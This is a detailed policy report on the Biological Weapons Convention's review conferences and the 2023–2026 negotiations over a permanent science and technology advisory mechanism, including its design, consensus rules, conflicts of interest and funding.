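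Delegates had two days to cover four large subjects: new advances, the assessment and management of risks, a code of conduct for scientists, and anything else relevant. They discussed gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), the growing number of amateur biologists, and the combination of AI with biotechnology. One guest described technologies that could help in a severe pandemic, such as widespread genetic sequencing. Sixteen of the 96 delegations joined the discussion of new advances, including one that spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries.

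Trade politics affected even the agenda, which specified "particular attention to positive implications". Article X provides for members' access to biology for peaceful purposes, and many developing countries fear that discussion of risks will be used as an excuse to restrict exports. Several delegations repeated this concern at the meeting.

The meeting produced much less. The agreed report lists who presented papers and who spoke, but it describes the discussion of each of the four subjects with the same sentence: "Various views were expressed during the consideration of this agenda item." The substance is in an annexed summary that Nikolaichik wrote on his own responsibility, and the members noted that it "had not been agreed and had no status".

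One government proposed that the meeting recommend a permanent scientific committee. Some delegations objected on procedural grounds and others disliked the wording, so the proposal also went into the annex.

The summary is still useful. It records, for example, that the BWC has no agreed definition of biosafety or biosecurity, and that members' risk assessment methods ranged from statistical models to structured discussion. But it attributes most opinions to "some" or "many" states and does not identify which advances matter most, so an official who had missed the meeting would have learned what people discussed and little about what to do.

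The report then went to the yearly Meeting of States Parties, which also worked by consensus. Members considered several ways of recording the results of the expert meetings but chose none. The pandemic delayed the meetings planned for 2020. At the 2022 review conference, members said that the meetings had been an important forum for exchanging experience, but that the conference "regrets that no consensus was reached" on their deliberations or possible outcomes. The OPCW's Board also gives non-binding advice, but it adopts its own findings and recommendations.

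### Conferences that failed to agree

Three review conferences have ended without an important part of what members had expected from them.

| Conference | What members lost | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | The final declaration and its review of each article | Yearly meetings from 2003 |
| 2016 | A programme of expert meetings | A final declaration, yearly Meetings of States Parties and the Implementation Support Unit |
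| 2022 | The final declaration, and any agreed result from the 2018–2020 expert meetings | A work programme for 2023 to 2026, the BWC Working Group and a larger support unit |

The first failure followed the collapse of the protocol talks. In July 2001 the United States rejected the whole approach behind the draft protocol, and the dispute dominated the review conference that opened in November. The conference's president suspended it for almost a year while looking for a compromise. When the members returned, they gave up on reviewing the treaty article by article and agreed only on the yearly meetings. The unadopted draft declaration largely repeated the 1996 wording on Article I, so the failure had little effect on the statements on scope.

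At the 2016 conference, Iran wanted negotiations on measures to strengthen compliance, building partly on the old protocol, and refused to support another programme of meetings like the earlier ones. Hart writes in *Biological arms control* that the conference could not agree on a final declaration. That appears to be a mistake, because the 2022 Final Document cites paragraph 77 of the 2016 declaration. Members lost the expert meetings, and with them their yearly discussion of science, until they agreed on a new programme in December 2017.

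In 2022 the Committee of the Whole met 11 times to review the articles but ended with only a compilation of proposals on which it had no consensus. On the last day the president presented a draft declaration, which also failed. The members' most recent agreed statement on Article I therefore dates from 2016. The conference also adopted no Solemn Declaration, the general political commitment to the treaty that usually opens the text. Lentzos reports that Richard Guthrie considered this perhaps a greater loss than the article-by-article review. The members did decide to develop a permanent mechanism for reviewing science.

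When a review conference breaks down, additional understandings from earlier conferences, including the 1986 and 2006 statements, still stand because they have no expiry date. Meetings and staff posts, however, end unless the members renew them. A government that blocks consensus therefore cannot easily narrow the ban, but it can stop the discussions that help other governments apply it.

Agreement has sometimes depended on leaving out the most important facts. In 1980 members put off discussing a suspicious outbreak of disease in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk until they had adopted their declaration. In 1996 their Final Document omitted Iraq's admission that it had violated the treaty. Revill and colleagues present this as a way to protect consensus, and it allowed both conferences to finish. So a conference's success is weak evidence that members have faced the main dangers.

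### Whether a broad ban is enough

The BWC's record gives some support to people who doubt that it needs a science body. Its ban was written before genetic engineering became practical, and members have since confirmed that it covers engineered, synthetic and altered organisms. Two conferences ended without a declaration, but this did not narrow the ban's scope. In BWPP's account of the 2022 debate, delegations disagreed about whether to mention particular scientific advances, but none is reported to have said that any of these advances fell outside Article I. Members have maintained the ban's scope without a budget for scientific advice. At the 2019 meeting, some questioned the need for anything more and warned against simple comparisons with the OPCW, whose treaty works very differently.

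A government that knows an advance falls under the ban still knows very little about how to respond to it. In 1980 the members were right that Article I covered recent science, but the paper they were given underestimated what genetic engineering would soon make possible. A health ministry that relied on that paper would have had little reason to prepare, and the correction came six years later. The Soviet Union, which helped write the paper, was running a secret weapons programme, as Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The broad ban did not stop that programme, and a science body would not have stopped it either, but independent scientists might have given other governments a better idea of what such a programme could achieve.

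Governments also need scientific advice for decisions unrelated to the scope of Article I. CBW Events lists verification, international cooperation, preparedness and national laws among the areas that depend on a better understanding of new developments. Repeating that the treaty applies to all of science does not help a parliament decide which experiments need a licence. The breadth of the 2006 wording may even have made matters worse, because delegates can now agree that Article I covers a new technique without examining it.

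The reply is strongest for countries without large research institutes. The United States and the United Kingdom can ask their own scientists what gene editing means for their laws and defences. Most other members have fewer experts to ask, and at review conferences they have had to rely on a shared paper. No more than ten governments contributed to it in any year from 1980 to 2006.

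## Designs proposed for a permanent BWC science body

BWC members have proposed ways to get regular scientific advice since their first review conference in 1980, when Argentina suggested periodic evaluations of science. In 1986 the Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts, and in 2001 the European Union called for an advisory panel. Members adopted none of these ideas. By 2023 they were discussing three designs: a small board like the OPCW's, a body open to experts from every member, and a hybrid in which an open forum gathers information and a smaller group writes the reports.

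### A small board

The Russian Federation's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2016) contains a full plan for a Scientific Advisory Committee, including draft terms of reference and rules of procedure. Russia estimated that the existing meetings left about four and a half hours a year for reviewing new science. The proposed committee would have about 20 members, who would meet and report every year and write a combined report for the next review conference.

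BWC members belong to three regional groups: the Western Group, the Eastern European Group, and the Non-Aligned Movement and Other States. Each group would choose its share of the committee's experts by consensus for five-year terms. The experts could work for universities, companies or armed forces but would serve as individuals. Governments could also set up temporary working groups, as the OPCW does. Russia suggested asking someone from Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute, to help ensure a good mix of expertise.

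In 2019 Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden proposed a similar board of 21, with seven members from each regional group and a roster of outside experts to call on. Giving each group the same number of seats would favour the two smaller groups, since the non-aligned group has far more countries.

The main advantage of a board is continuity. The same people meet repeatedly, learn what the treaty requires and get used to drafting together, so they can answer a question fairly quickly. But 20 or so people cannot cover all of biology, and most of the BWC's 189 members would have no citizen on the board. A government that distrusted the board's findings could say it had played no part in them.

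### A body open to every member

The United States took the opposite approach in 2016, proposing a body open to experts nominated by any member, probably one or two each. It would meet once a year and otherwise work by email and teleconference. Britain proposed a week-long meeting of government experts each spring, under a scientist chosen by the members. Finland, Norway and Sweden also supported an open process, so Sweden had backed both designs by 2019. The president of the 2016 review conference included the open design in a draft decision, but members did not adopt it.

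Some governments consider it a matter of principle that every member may take part in any discussion under the treaty. A body open to all members can also draw on more kinds of expertise, and its meetings let scientists from countries with small research budgets learn from colleagues elsewhere.

A body open to all members would work more slowly and with less focus. With two experts from each member, it could have 378 participants, many of them new each year. Governments could also send whomever they liked, including people more interested in politics than biology. In April 2016, IAP, a global network of science academies, discussed that year's proposals at a roundtable with participants from 13 countries. According to IAP's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, one working group thought that an open body would spend too much of its meeting agreeing on a report. The chair could write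 a report alone more quickly, but it would carry less weight than an agreed one, as did the chair's summary of the 2019 expert meeting.

The roundtable did not settle on either design.

### The UNIDIR study and the hybrid

The best evidence on what members want comes from *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2021), a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) study by Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli. They reviewed 20 advisory bodies outside the BWC, held 19 interviews with people experienced in such work, read past proposals, and sent an anonymous survey to all 183 countries that were then members.

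Forty-two countries replied, and 39 of them called a science review mechanism important or essential. Those less convinced said it made little sense without a verification system, or before members had created an institution for peaceful cooperation under Article X. On size, 23 countries preferred limited membership and 12 preferred an open body. The Western and non-aligned groups were each divided on this.

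The figures are a rough guide at best, and the 23 to 12 result should not be taken as the view of the whole membership. Fewer than a quarter of members answered, and those that cared about the subject were presumably more likely to do so. The Western Group supplied 17 of the replies, almost as many as the much larger non-aligned group. The study was also a joint project with the German government, which had proposed a board two years earlier, though that does not make the figures wrong.

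Revill and colleagues thought the two designs might be closer in practice than they looked. A board would need working groups to fill gaps in its knowledge, and many members would never send anyone to an open body. The researchers therefore outlined a hybrid:

1. Experts nominated by any member, and some from outside government, meet for a week to discuss the science.
2. An official from the Implementation Support Unit turns the discussion into a factual technical report.
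3. A committee of 20 experts uses that report to write short briefings and, where appropriate, recommendations.
4. The committee's leaders present the results at the yearly Meeting of States Parties.

Members could also reverse the order, with a small group doing preparatory work before an open meeting. Either way, a hybrid lets every government contribute without requiring hundreds of people to draft a text. But it is slower than a board working alone, because each question has to pass through two groups. It also only partly solves the problem of legitimacy, since governments may still argue over who sits on the committee that interprets the open meeting's findings.

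#### The 2023 debate

The 2022 review conference asked the BWC Working Group to recommend a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. North Macedonia submitted draft terms of reference as the conference closed, and many delegations treated them as a starting point when the group discussed science in August 2023, according to BWPP (2023).

Delegates also often referred to new papers from Britain, Russia and Iran. All three governments had made proposals in 2016, when Britain favoured an open body and Russia favoured a board. Iran's earlier paper had stressed sharing know-how and technology. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* likewise describes peaceful cooperation and technology transfer as Iran's dominant concern.

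BWPP's *Discussions on the possible S&T developments review mechanism* (2023) reports that a considerable majority of the speakers who expressed a preference now wanted a hybrid. That settled the argument over size, but they still disagreed about how the hybrid's parts would fit together, who would set its agenda and which meeting would oversee it.

### Who picks the topics?

The BWC has no Director-General to put questions to a science body. Revill and colleagues list five others who could do this: the review conference, the yearly Meeting of States Parties, an intermediary body, the chairs of the yearly meetings working with the support unit, and the experts themselves.

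Australia, Britain, Japan, New Zealand and the United States had suggested using the yearly meeting, which would be much quicker than waiting up to five years for a review conference. But both meetings work by consensus, so one government could keep an awkward subject off the agenda. For this reason, a survey respondent warned that topics must not be open to a veto.

In the survey, 33 of 37 countries thought it important or essential for members to help set priorities, and 33 of 39 said the same of the experts. Both can do so, as in the European Union, where science advisers take requests from the European Commission and can also suggest subjects. The advisers then write a scoping paper to check that science can answer the question.

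The International Science Council, a body of 250 scientific unions and associations, formed an expert group in August 2024 to advise the BWC negotiators. The resulting paper, Forman, Stevance and Popovici's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), makes seven recommendations. Members should create an independent advisory body, and that body should:

- rank scientific issues by a structured method;
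- look ahead for new risks and opportunities;
- learn from governments how they use its advice;
- be diverse and transparent;
- promote responsible science and the norm against biological weapons;
- communicate clearly with policymakers.

Forman and colleagues warn that setting topics for review only once a year may already be too slow. They propose that experts score each possible topic from 1 to 5 on criteria such as urgency, novelty, technical maturity, potential for weaponisation and potential benefits. A new gene-editing method might score high on novelty but low on maturity, while an old way of spreading a known germ might score the other way round.

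Scoring would make the experts' reasons visible, and a government that wanted to drop a high-scoring topic would have to explain why. Politics would still affect the results, because someone must decide how much each criterion counts. A country worried about attacks would give more weight to weaponisation, while one seeking access to biotechnology would give more to benefits. One of the ten criteria, the feasibility of regulation, could count for or against a topic, since a topic might deserve attention because governments can easily regulate it or because they cannot.

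### Who picks the experts?

Under the Russian plan, a regional group would have to agree on all its appointments. This would give the group's members a say, but any one of them could block a well-qualified scientist from a rival country. In the UNIDIR hybrid, members would nominate candidates and the chair of the yearly meeting would select the committee. This would avoid a veto over individuals but give that year's chair a lot of influence.

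Nearly all survey respondents wanted technical expertise (39 of 41) and geographical balance (37 of 40). These aims can conflict in a small group. Revill and colleagues cite research on the World Health Organization's advisory committees, which found that some technical fields have very few experts worldwide, so a committee that puts regional balance first may miss the people it needs.

Forman and colleagues suggest that governments find nominees through open calls to scientists in their countries. An open call would reach people a foreign ministry does not know, although the ministry could still choose someone it trusted. Forman and colleagues also want the body's chair and vice-chairs to be scientists, and some members to have experience explaining science to diplomats. Besides biologists, they would include engineers, AI specialists and social scientists who study why a state might want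 biological weapons.

Independence is harder to arrange than balance. Most survey respondents favoured written instructions for experts to keep to technical matters (31 of 39) and declarations that they would act independently (26 of 39). Fewer than half wanted anyone to check the experts' credentials. Without such a check, a government could present a diplomat as an expert, and other governments would have few grounds for objecting.

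### Should the body recommend or only inform?

In 2016, Britain proposed that the body write balanced technical reports to inform other meetings, while the Nordic countries wanted it to make concrete recommendations. In the survey, 36 of 42 countries said the body should analyse science, 32 said it should make recommendations and 31 said it should provide information. Countries could choose more than one answer, and many evidently wanted all three.

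Scientists may not know enough about law or diplomacy to recommend what a government should do, and recommendations give governments more to disagree about. Some participants in the 2016 roundtable wanted the body to avoid policy altogether. IAP also records a warning that governments can use long technical discussions to delay decisions.

Yet a body that only informs may produce reports that few people use, as the BWC's yearly meetings did. A reasonable compromise is to let experts recommend technical steps, such as collecting certain data or setting up a working group, and leave legal and political choices to members.

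Technical answers can have practical results even when they seem remote from policy. Forman and colleagues cite a 2016 question to the OPCW's Board about the molecular structure of certain chemicals. The answer identified no new threat, but it led Britain to change how it implements the CWC.

The same paper suggests that, in place of the Director-General's written replies, a respected official from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs could respond to each report and explain which points bear on current negotiations. The official would have no power to carry out the advice, but a public response would make the advice harder for members to ignore.

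### How should it record disagreement?

The Russian Federation proposed that experts seek consensus on conclusions and recommendations, and report minority views if they could not reach it. The German-led plan also called for reports to include differences of opinion. In the survey, 24 of 40 countries supported including minority views, 18 wanted a procedure to narrow disagreements, and 16 supported voting.

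If a report can record dissent, one expert cannot block it. Readers can also see how certain a finding is, which they cannot learn from wording that everyone could accept. At an August 2026 meeting on the planned mechanism, speakers from other advisory bodies said that openly recording dissent could be more useful than consensus (UNIDIR, 2026).

Forman and colleagues worry that governments in a treaty body would judge a minority view by the nationality of the people who held it. They suggest describing every position without naming countries, or giving each finding a level of confidence, as the UN's climate panel does. In a committee of 20, delegations could often guess who had objected, but anonymity would at least spare scientists from having a formal objection recorded under their country's name.

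### How often should it meet and report?

Of the 39 countries that answered this question, 20 wanted two meetings a year and 13 wanted one. Even the single five-day session in the German-led plan would give experts several times the four and a half hours that Russia had complained about.

A yearly report suits a broad survey of science but not an urgent question. The European Union's advisers meet five or six times a year, and more often when someone needs advice quickly. A BWC body could hold some of its meetings online, although the 2016 roundtable heard that video links were unreliable in many parts of the world.

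### Who pays?

Half of the respondents (20 of 40) favoured combining compulsory contributions from all members with voluntary donations. Ten preferred donations alone, an option that appealed more to non-aligned countries. Revill and colleagues estimated the yearly cost of each design:

| Design | In-person meetings | Experts whose travel is covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small board | One week, plus three days for drafting | 25 at each meeting | $405,090 |
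| Small board, drafting online | One week | 25 | $329,630 |
| Open body | One week | 20 from poorer countries | $319,030 |
| Hybrid | One open week, plus three days for the committee | 20 from poorer countries, then 25 | $399,873 |

The open body looks cheapest mainly because governments would pay for most of the experts to attend. If 100 people attended, 80 would travel at their governments' expense. Including their travel, at the study's rate of $4,120 a person, would add about $330,000 and roughly double the estimated cost. None of the estimates includes interpretation, which could be expensive in a body that used all six UN languages.

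The largest cost in every design is $188,580 for a full-time official in the Implementation Support Unit. Members may already be paying for part of this, because the post they added in 2022 was understood to include work on science, according to BWPP. If all members shared the cost, many would pay less than $100 a year for any of the designs, so money alone does not explain why members have gone so long without a science body.

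### The Trieste exercise

The IAP network, by then called the InterAcademy Partnership, worked with the US National Academies to test the hybrid design by simulating a BWC science body, with AI as the topic. An online meeting in November 2023 served as the open forum and narrowed the questions. The smaller group then met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. The organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries, along with 20 online observers.

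The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes how the meeting worked. A chair and four vice-chairs ran it, two rapporteurs kept the record, and Jonathan Forman, later the lead author of the International Science Council paper, was science adviser. The officers included scientists from Iran and the United States. After three briefings, participants split into two groups to discuss how AI could help or harm security and international cooperation. They then reviewed a draft report and accepted a preliminary version as an accurate record.

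The group identified AI-assisted protein design as immediately relevant to the BWC because someone could misuse it to design toxins. It also pointed out that AI produces digital designs, and that making a weapon still requires a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI, and some participants feared that attention to AI would distract governments from older and easier methods. The group proposed an introductory guide to AI for BWC members, continuous review of the subject and a temporary working group on the most important questions.

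This was more specific than the agreed results of the 2019 expert meeting, and it took only two days. It suggests that scientists from many countries can produce a useful common account if someone prepares the questions and supports the drafting. But haste left the report inconsistent about whether AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries or widen it. The report attributes this to the first discussion, which had not considered what the tools cost to run.

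The exercise left out the parts of the job most likely to cause trouble. The organisers chose the participants, so no regional group had to agree on names, and even the "open" online meeting was by invitation. The group did not try to write recommendations or negotiate them with diplomats, and no government had to accept the report or pay for the next one. The organisers judged the exercise a success, which is fair for how the meetings were run, but they were assessing their own work.

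Some of the findings were also soon outdated. Participants said one limitation of protein design tools was that they did not extend to systems as complex as viruses, but by August 2026 the Chair of the BWC Working Group was citing reports of AI-designed viruses.

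## The BWC mechanism under negotiation, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, BWC members have been negotiating the details of a hybrid science body. It would have a large Review Group, to which every member could name one expert, and a smaller Reporting Committee to assess the science and write reports. By the end of August 2026, members had provisionally agreed on most of the text, but not on the use of consensus or the role of the yearly Meeting of States Parties. The last scheduled round of talks opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026.

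### The 2022 decision

The 2022 review conference decided to "develop with a view to establishing" a science body, as quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The body would assess relevant advances and advise members on them. It cannot be established until the Working Group recommends a design and a later conference adopts it.

The Working Group's mandate covers seven subjects: peaceful cooperation, science and technology, confidence-building, verification, national laws, help for countries under biological attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. The group may also propose legally binding measures. It must adopt a single report on all of this by consensus, so a dispute over trade or verification can hold up the science body even if nobody objects to that body.

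The conference urged the group to finish before the end of 2025 if it could, and gave it meeting time until the end of 2026. The group's report then goes to the 2027 review conference, unless members request a special conference sooner.

### Four years of drafting

CBW Events reported that, by August 2024, most delegates who stated a preference were content with a hybrid, even if they did not much like parts of it. They also broadly agreed that science, not politics, should lead the process.

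Choosing the smaller body was harder. A year later delegates were still looking for a precedent, and the Chair pointed to the General Committee, a group of about the same size that each review conference appoints to help run it. The comparison is not very helpful, because General Committee members represent governments, while the science committee's members are supposed to be independent experts.

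The Chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, issued a full draft of the group's report on 1 October 2025. By the end of the December 2025 session, delegates had reached the top of page 21 of a 29-page version and agreed about half the text, according to CBW Events. The group then moved five of its August 2026 meeting days to an extra session in February. Meyer limited speakers at that session to three minutes on a paragraph, with two more if someone proposed new wording, but the opening day still brought few significant advances, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026).

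Meyer's drafts mark text in green once delegates have agreed to it in a formal meeting, and in yellow if they have agreed only in informal talks. Even green text is provisional, since no government has to stand by a paragraph if the report as a whole fails.

### One topic, from assignment to report

The October 2025 draft laid out the whole procedure, and later versions have kept its main structure. A good test of the procedure is mirror biology, the study of molecules, and possibly one day whole organisms, that are mirror images of those in known life. UNODA reports that Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security briefed delegates on the field in August 2026 and suggested that a future science mechanism could track it.

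Under the October draft, a review conference or special conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the yearly Meeting of States Parties could assign specific topics only within those themes. For example, if the conference chose synthetic biology, any member state or the mechanism's own experts could propose mirror biology as a topic, and the yearly meeting could assign it.

The Review Group would discuss the topic first, at a four-day meeting held within 90 days of the yearly meeting. Each of the 189 members could send one expert in a relevant field. A country without an expert could send an observer and submit written views. If every country took part and the group met for the usual six hours a day, each expert would have less than eight minutes to speak on all of that year's topics combined. The group could realistically produce only a broad overview, which is its task under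 the draft.

The Reporting Committee would use that overview to write a report with findings and recommendations. It would have 25 members and meet twice a year for three days. The review conference would appoint them from governments' nominees, who could come from universities, industry or defence organisations. They would serve as individuals, as members of the OPCW's Board do.

If mirror biology needed closer study, the Committee could recommend a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outsiders. The mechanism's chair would propose the group to all member states in writing, and it could go ahead only if none objected by a deadline, which is known as a silence procedure. The list of experts would then need approval in the same way, so a single government could block the group by objecting to its subject or its members. The group also could not start without enough money.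 The OPCW's Director-General can set up a similar group without asking governments' permission.

The Committee's report and the Review Group's overview would go to the next Meeting of States Parties. Advice on a topic assigned one December would thus arrive the following December, or later if the topic needed a working group. The mechanism would also write a broad study of science for each review conference. The draft makes the mechanism purely advisory and rules out any authority over policy.

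#### Staff, money and renewal

Compulsory contributions from all members would pay for the yearly meetings of both bodies, the Committee members' participation, and three new full-time posts in the Implementation Support Unit, which now has four staff. At the rate in UNIDIR's 2021 study, these posts would cost about $566,000 a year, more than the study's estimate for an entire hybrid mechanism. Extra activities such as working groups could draw on both compulsory and voluntary funds.

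Governments would presumably pay for their own experts to attend the Review Group, which could keep poorer countries away unless donors helped. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the negotiations in August 2026.

The mechanism's mandate would end at the next review conference unless members renewed it. This would let governments correct a poor design after a few years, but if a review conference broke down, the mechanism could disappear, as the programme of expert meetings did in 2016.

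### What changed by August 2026

Negotiators produced seven revisions of the report around the August 2026 session. The Implementation Support Unit circulated the last of them, Rev.7, on 27 August. By the unit's count, 93.5 per cent of the whole report was then green or yellow, CBW Events reported. The main known changes to the science mechanism since October 2025 are these:

| Matter | October 2025 draft | After the August 2026 session |
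|---|---|---|
| Topics | Review conference sets themes; yearly meeting may assign topics within them | Review conference assigns topics; member states may approve others (agreed) |
| Chair and two vice-chairs | Yearly meeting appoints them | Review Group appoints them from its own members (partly agreed) |
| Yearly reports | Go to the yearly meeting | Review Group reports to member states; review conference receives a five-year compilation (agreed) |
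| Formal meetings | Review Group members may attend online | In person in Geneva; the Committee may also meet informally online (agreed) |
| Vacancies on the Committee | President of the review conference picks a replacement | Member states pick from a reserve list at an informal meeting (agreed) |
| Conflicts of interest | Experts disclose them; the chair may ask an expert to step aside | Experts submit a statement, with no stated penalty for a false one (disputed) |
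| Renewal | Review conference must renew the mandate | The same, with a review of how well the mechanism works (agreed, except for the words "by consensus") |

The October draft was also ambiguous about who could sit on the Committee. Its opening decision described members as "drawn from" the Review Group, but the detailed terms let each government put forward one or more candidates without mentioning that restriction. On 21 August the United States and Russia discovered that they understood the reserve list differently. The Americans had assumed that reserves would come from the Review Group, while the Russians thought that they could be outsiders. If all Committee members had to come from the Review Group, a government with two leading specialists could offer only the one it had named to that group.

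### When should governments receive the reports?

By August 2026 the paragraph on the Committee's annual report included a disputed phrase that would send the report to the review conference for consideration. On 18 August Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets around the phrase, and nobody objected. This meant keeping the phrase, but several delegations thought he was deleting it. The United Nations' machine-made transcript, *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, records the long argument that followed.

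Russia wanted to keep the phrase. Its delegate argued that Article XII assigns the review conference to consider new science, and that the article has not changed. Cuba also rejected sending the reports to the yearly meeting. Iran proposed that the Committee send the Review Group a consolidated report in the year before each review conference, so that governments would receive advice only through the body in which every country has a seat.

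The British delegate replied that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine their value. The United States, supported by France, Germany and South Korea, proposed sending the reports to the Meeting of States Parties every year. Panama compared the science body with the planned cooperation mechanism, whose projects would not have to wait five years for approval. Singapore would accept any wording that led to timely reports, preferably annual ones.

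Article XII only weakly supports the Russian position. It does not reserve discussion of science for review conferences, and members have discussed science at yearly meetings many times since 2003. Russia's own 2016 plan included yearly reports. The Russian argument makes more sense as an objection to giving the yearly meeting new powers, which was a separate dispute.

Niger's delegate suggested including both yearly reports and a consolidated one in the text. Pakistan, which led the small-group talks on science, brought back a compromise along these lines on 19 August. The Review Group would report to member states every year, and the review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. Delegates marked the three relevant paragraphs green.

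Under the compromise, governments that wanted prompt advice would get it yearly, while Iran and Russia kept the Review Group between the Committee and the member states. The compromise does not settle whether any meeting will discuss the yearly reports. If the Implementation Support Unit only emailed them to capitals, a small foreign ministry might not read them, though a large country's scientists probably would.

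The order of meetings could also cause delays. When Iran made its proposal, Germany pointed out that the Review Group might meet before the Committee had finished its report. Under the October 2025 timetable, the Review Group meets early in the year and the Committee meets afterwards. Unless the Review Group held an extra meeting or approved reports in writing, the Committee's findings could be delayed until the following year.

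### The role of the yearly meeting

Under the October 2025 draft, the Meeting of States Parties would assign topics, appoint the mechanism's chair and vice-chairs, and manage its budget and organisation. By August 2026 members disagreed so strongly about these powers that Meyer set the whole subject aside to let other work continue.

Russia objected to every new reference to the yearly meeting. On 21 August, for example, it accepted a paragraph on replacing Committee members except for the words that would have let that meeting replace them. Delegates settled on an informal gathering of member states, which could take place online and would cost nothing extra. They also agreed that member states could approve additional topics between review conferences, but did not specify at which meeting.

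Such wording lets members agree on a paragraph but postpones the decision about who approves an urgent topic, adjusts the budget or deals with a chair who resigns. If the yearly meeting is not allowed to do these things, members would have to use written procedures, call a special conference or wait up to five years.

The yearly meetings exist only because review conferences keep authorising them, and the current authorisation ends in 2026, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). A mechanism that relied on them for everything would be in difficulty if the 2027 review conference did not renew them. But that conference would also be creating the mechanism, and could authorise both in the same decision.

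### Consensus

Under the October 2025 draft, the experts would adopt each report by consensus, "including different and any minority views". Depending largely on the chair, an expert who disagreed with a finding could either have the disagreement recorded or exercise an effective veto by refusing to accept the report until colleagues softened the finding.

The dispute in August 2026 was mainly about decisions by governments. Several paragraphs had "by consensus" in brackets, including those on appointing the Reporting Committee and renewing the mechanism's mandate. Russia treated consensus as essential, and on 21 August it rejected a compromise on part of the founding decision after Germany asked for brackets around the same two words. Meyer had also set this subject aside, so delegates agreed to the surrounding text and left "by consensus" for later.

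Writing "by consensus" into the mechanism would rule out the vote that conference rules allow as a last resort. This would matter most for renewal, because the mandate lapses without a decision to extend it, and a single government could end the mechanism by withholding agreement. One government could also block the full list of 25 appointments to exclude one scientist.

Supporters of the wording can argue that governments will trust advice more if nobody has been outvoted on who gives it. The OPCW's 2021 vote supports this somewhat, since several countries that abstained objected to the growing use of votes. Requiring consensus for appointments might be reasonable, with some way of filling seats if it fails. The case for making the mechanism's survival depend on consensus seems weaker.

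### Conflicts of interest

Delegates have long agreed that the experts should act as individuals. They disagree about whether experts should have to declare interests that could affect their judgement, such as shares in a biotechnology company.

Under the August 2026 text, members of the Committee and working groups would be asked to send the Implementation Support Unit a statement about any activity that could affect their impartiality, or appear to. Russia wanted to delete this paragraph. It argued that the nominating government already vouches for its expert, that countries have different practices, and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. Cuba said that nobody could verify the statements and that another paragraph already covered independence.

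Canada's delegate, who has a scientific background, answered that declarations of interest are routine in science and seldom lead to punishment. The United States added that people with useful experience often have interests to declare, and that governments should know about those interests when weighing their advice. France proposed that experts declare their interests before appointment, and Peru wanted them to keep doing so throughout their terms.

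Meyer repeatedly asked whether the blame for an expert's lie would fall on the expert or on the nominating government. Britain suggested that the chair of the body concerned could review the expert's membership. India proposed making the statement a voluntary act of good faith, partly because it thought experience with other treaties showed how such rules could become political. Panama replied that a voluntary declaration could weaken the mechanism.

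The best evidence on this point comes from the OPCW, whose Board has required disclosure for years. Poland's delegate, who spoke from experience of the Board, knew of no case in which a government had abused the rule to attack a member's impartiality. This is only one delegate's recollection, but Russia gave no counterexample. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events, who has served on advisory committees, adds that a false declaration can damage an expert's reputation and future funding. That risk gives most scientists a reason to be honest even without a formal penalty, but it would have less effect on an expert whose career depended on the government that nominated him.

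Delegates moved on without agreeing on the paragraph. The October 2025 draft had been stricter. It included a code of conduct and allowed the chair and vice-chairs to suspend or dismiss an expert. According to Germany, delegates had since deleted language on the consequences of an undeclared conflict of interest.

### Geography and gender

Every country can name someone to the Review Group, so regional balance matters most for the Committee's 25 seats. An earlier version of the text called for "due reflection" of a fair geographical distribution. Niger thought this promised only an effort towards balance, so it wanted the text to require that the membership reflect "equitable geographical representation". Many delegations supported the change. Uganda's delegate said that his country has frequent outbreaks of disease and should be present when experts discuss them.

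Most speakers favoured the phrase "gender balance", which Meyer defended as established UN language. Russia and Iran preferred a reference to equal opportunities for men and women. The United States wanted neither the geographical nor the gender wording. On 18 August it was the only delegation that would not join a consensus, and it gave no reason at that meeting.

Pakistan proposed new language on 21 August. Spain objected that it weakened the reference to gender, and said that accepting "gender balance" had already been a concession. Panama, Cuba, Togo and Uganda also wanted stronger wording, and the paragraph remained unresolved.

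This dispute has less practical effect than the time spent on it suggests. Governments nominate the candidates and a conference appoints them, so the Committee's balance will depend mostly on whom governments nominate. The October 2025 draft separately listed range of expertise, geography and gender among the considerations for appointing the 25 members. An agreed standard would still give a region without a seat firmer grounds for complaint.

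### The link to peaceful cooperation

The 2022 conference paired the science body with a second mechanism, on international cooperation and assistance under Article X. Under the October 2025 draft, a steering group of 20 countries would recommend projects, such as laboratory training, and a voluntary fund would pay for them. The Meeting of States Parties would spend up to a day each year overseeing the work.

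The two mechanisms are somewhat connected in practice, because the steering group would work with the science body to spot discoveries that could open new areas for cooperation. The political connection is stronger, because many developing countries want the cooperation mechanism at least as much as scientific advice and have little reason to accept one without the other. In August 2026, delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two founding decisions would mirror each other.

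This makes the science body depend on old arguments about trade and money. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what might help a weapons programme. On 21 August delegates agreed on a paragraph recalling what earlier review conferences had said about restrictions on transfers, but not on whether to mention Article X in a clause about national regulations.

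States divided differently over the cooperation fund. India recalled that the fund had started as a compulsory charge on all members, and that supporters had accepted voluntary contributions for the sake of consensus. The Netherlands wanted donors such as the European Union, which is not a BWC member, to be able to contribute, and said it was otherwise unlikely to give money itself. The United States opposed contributions from non-members, which every other delegation that spoke on the point favoured.

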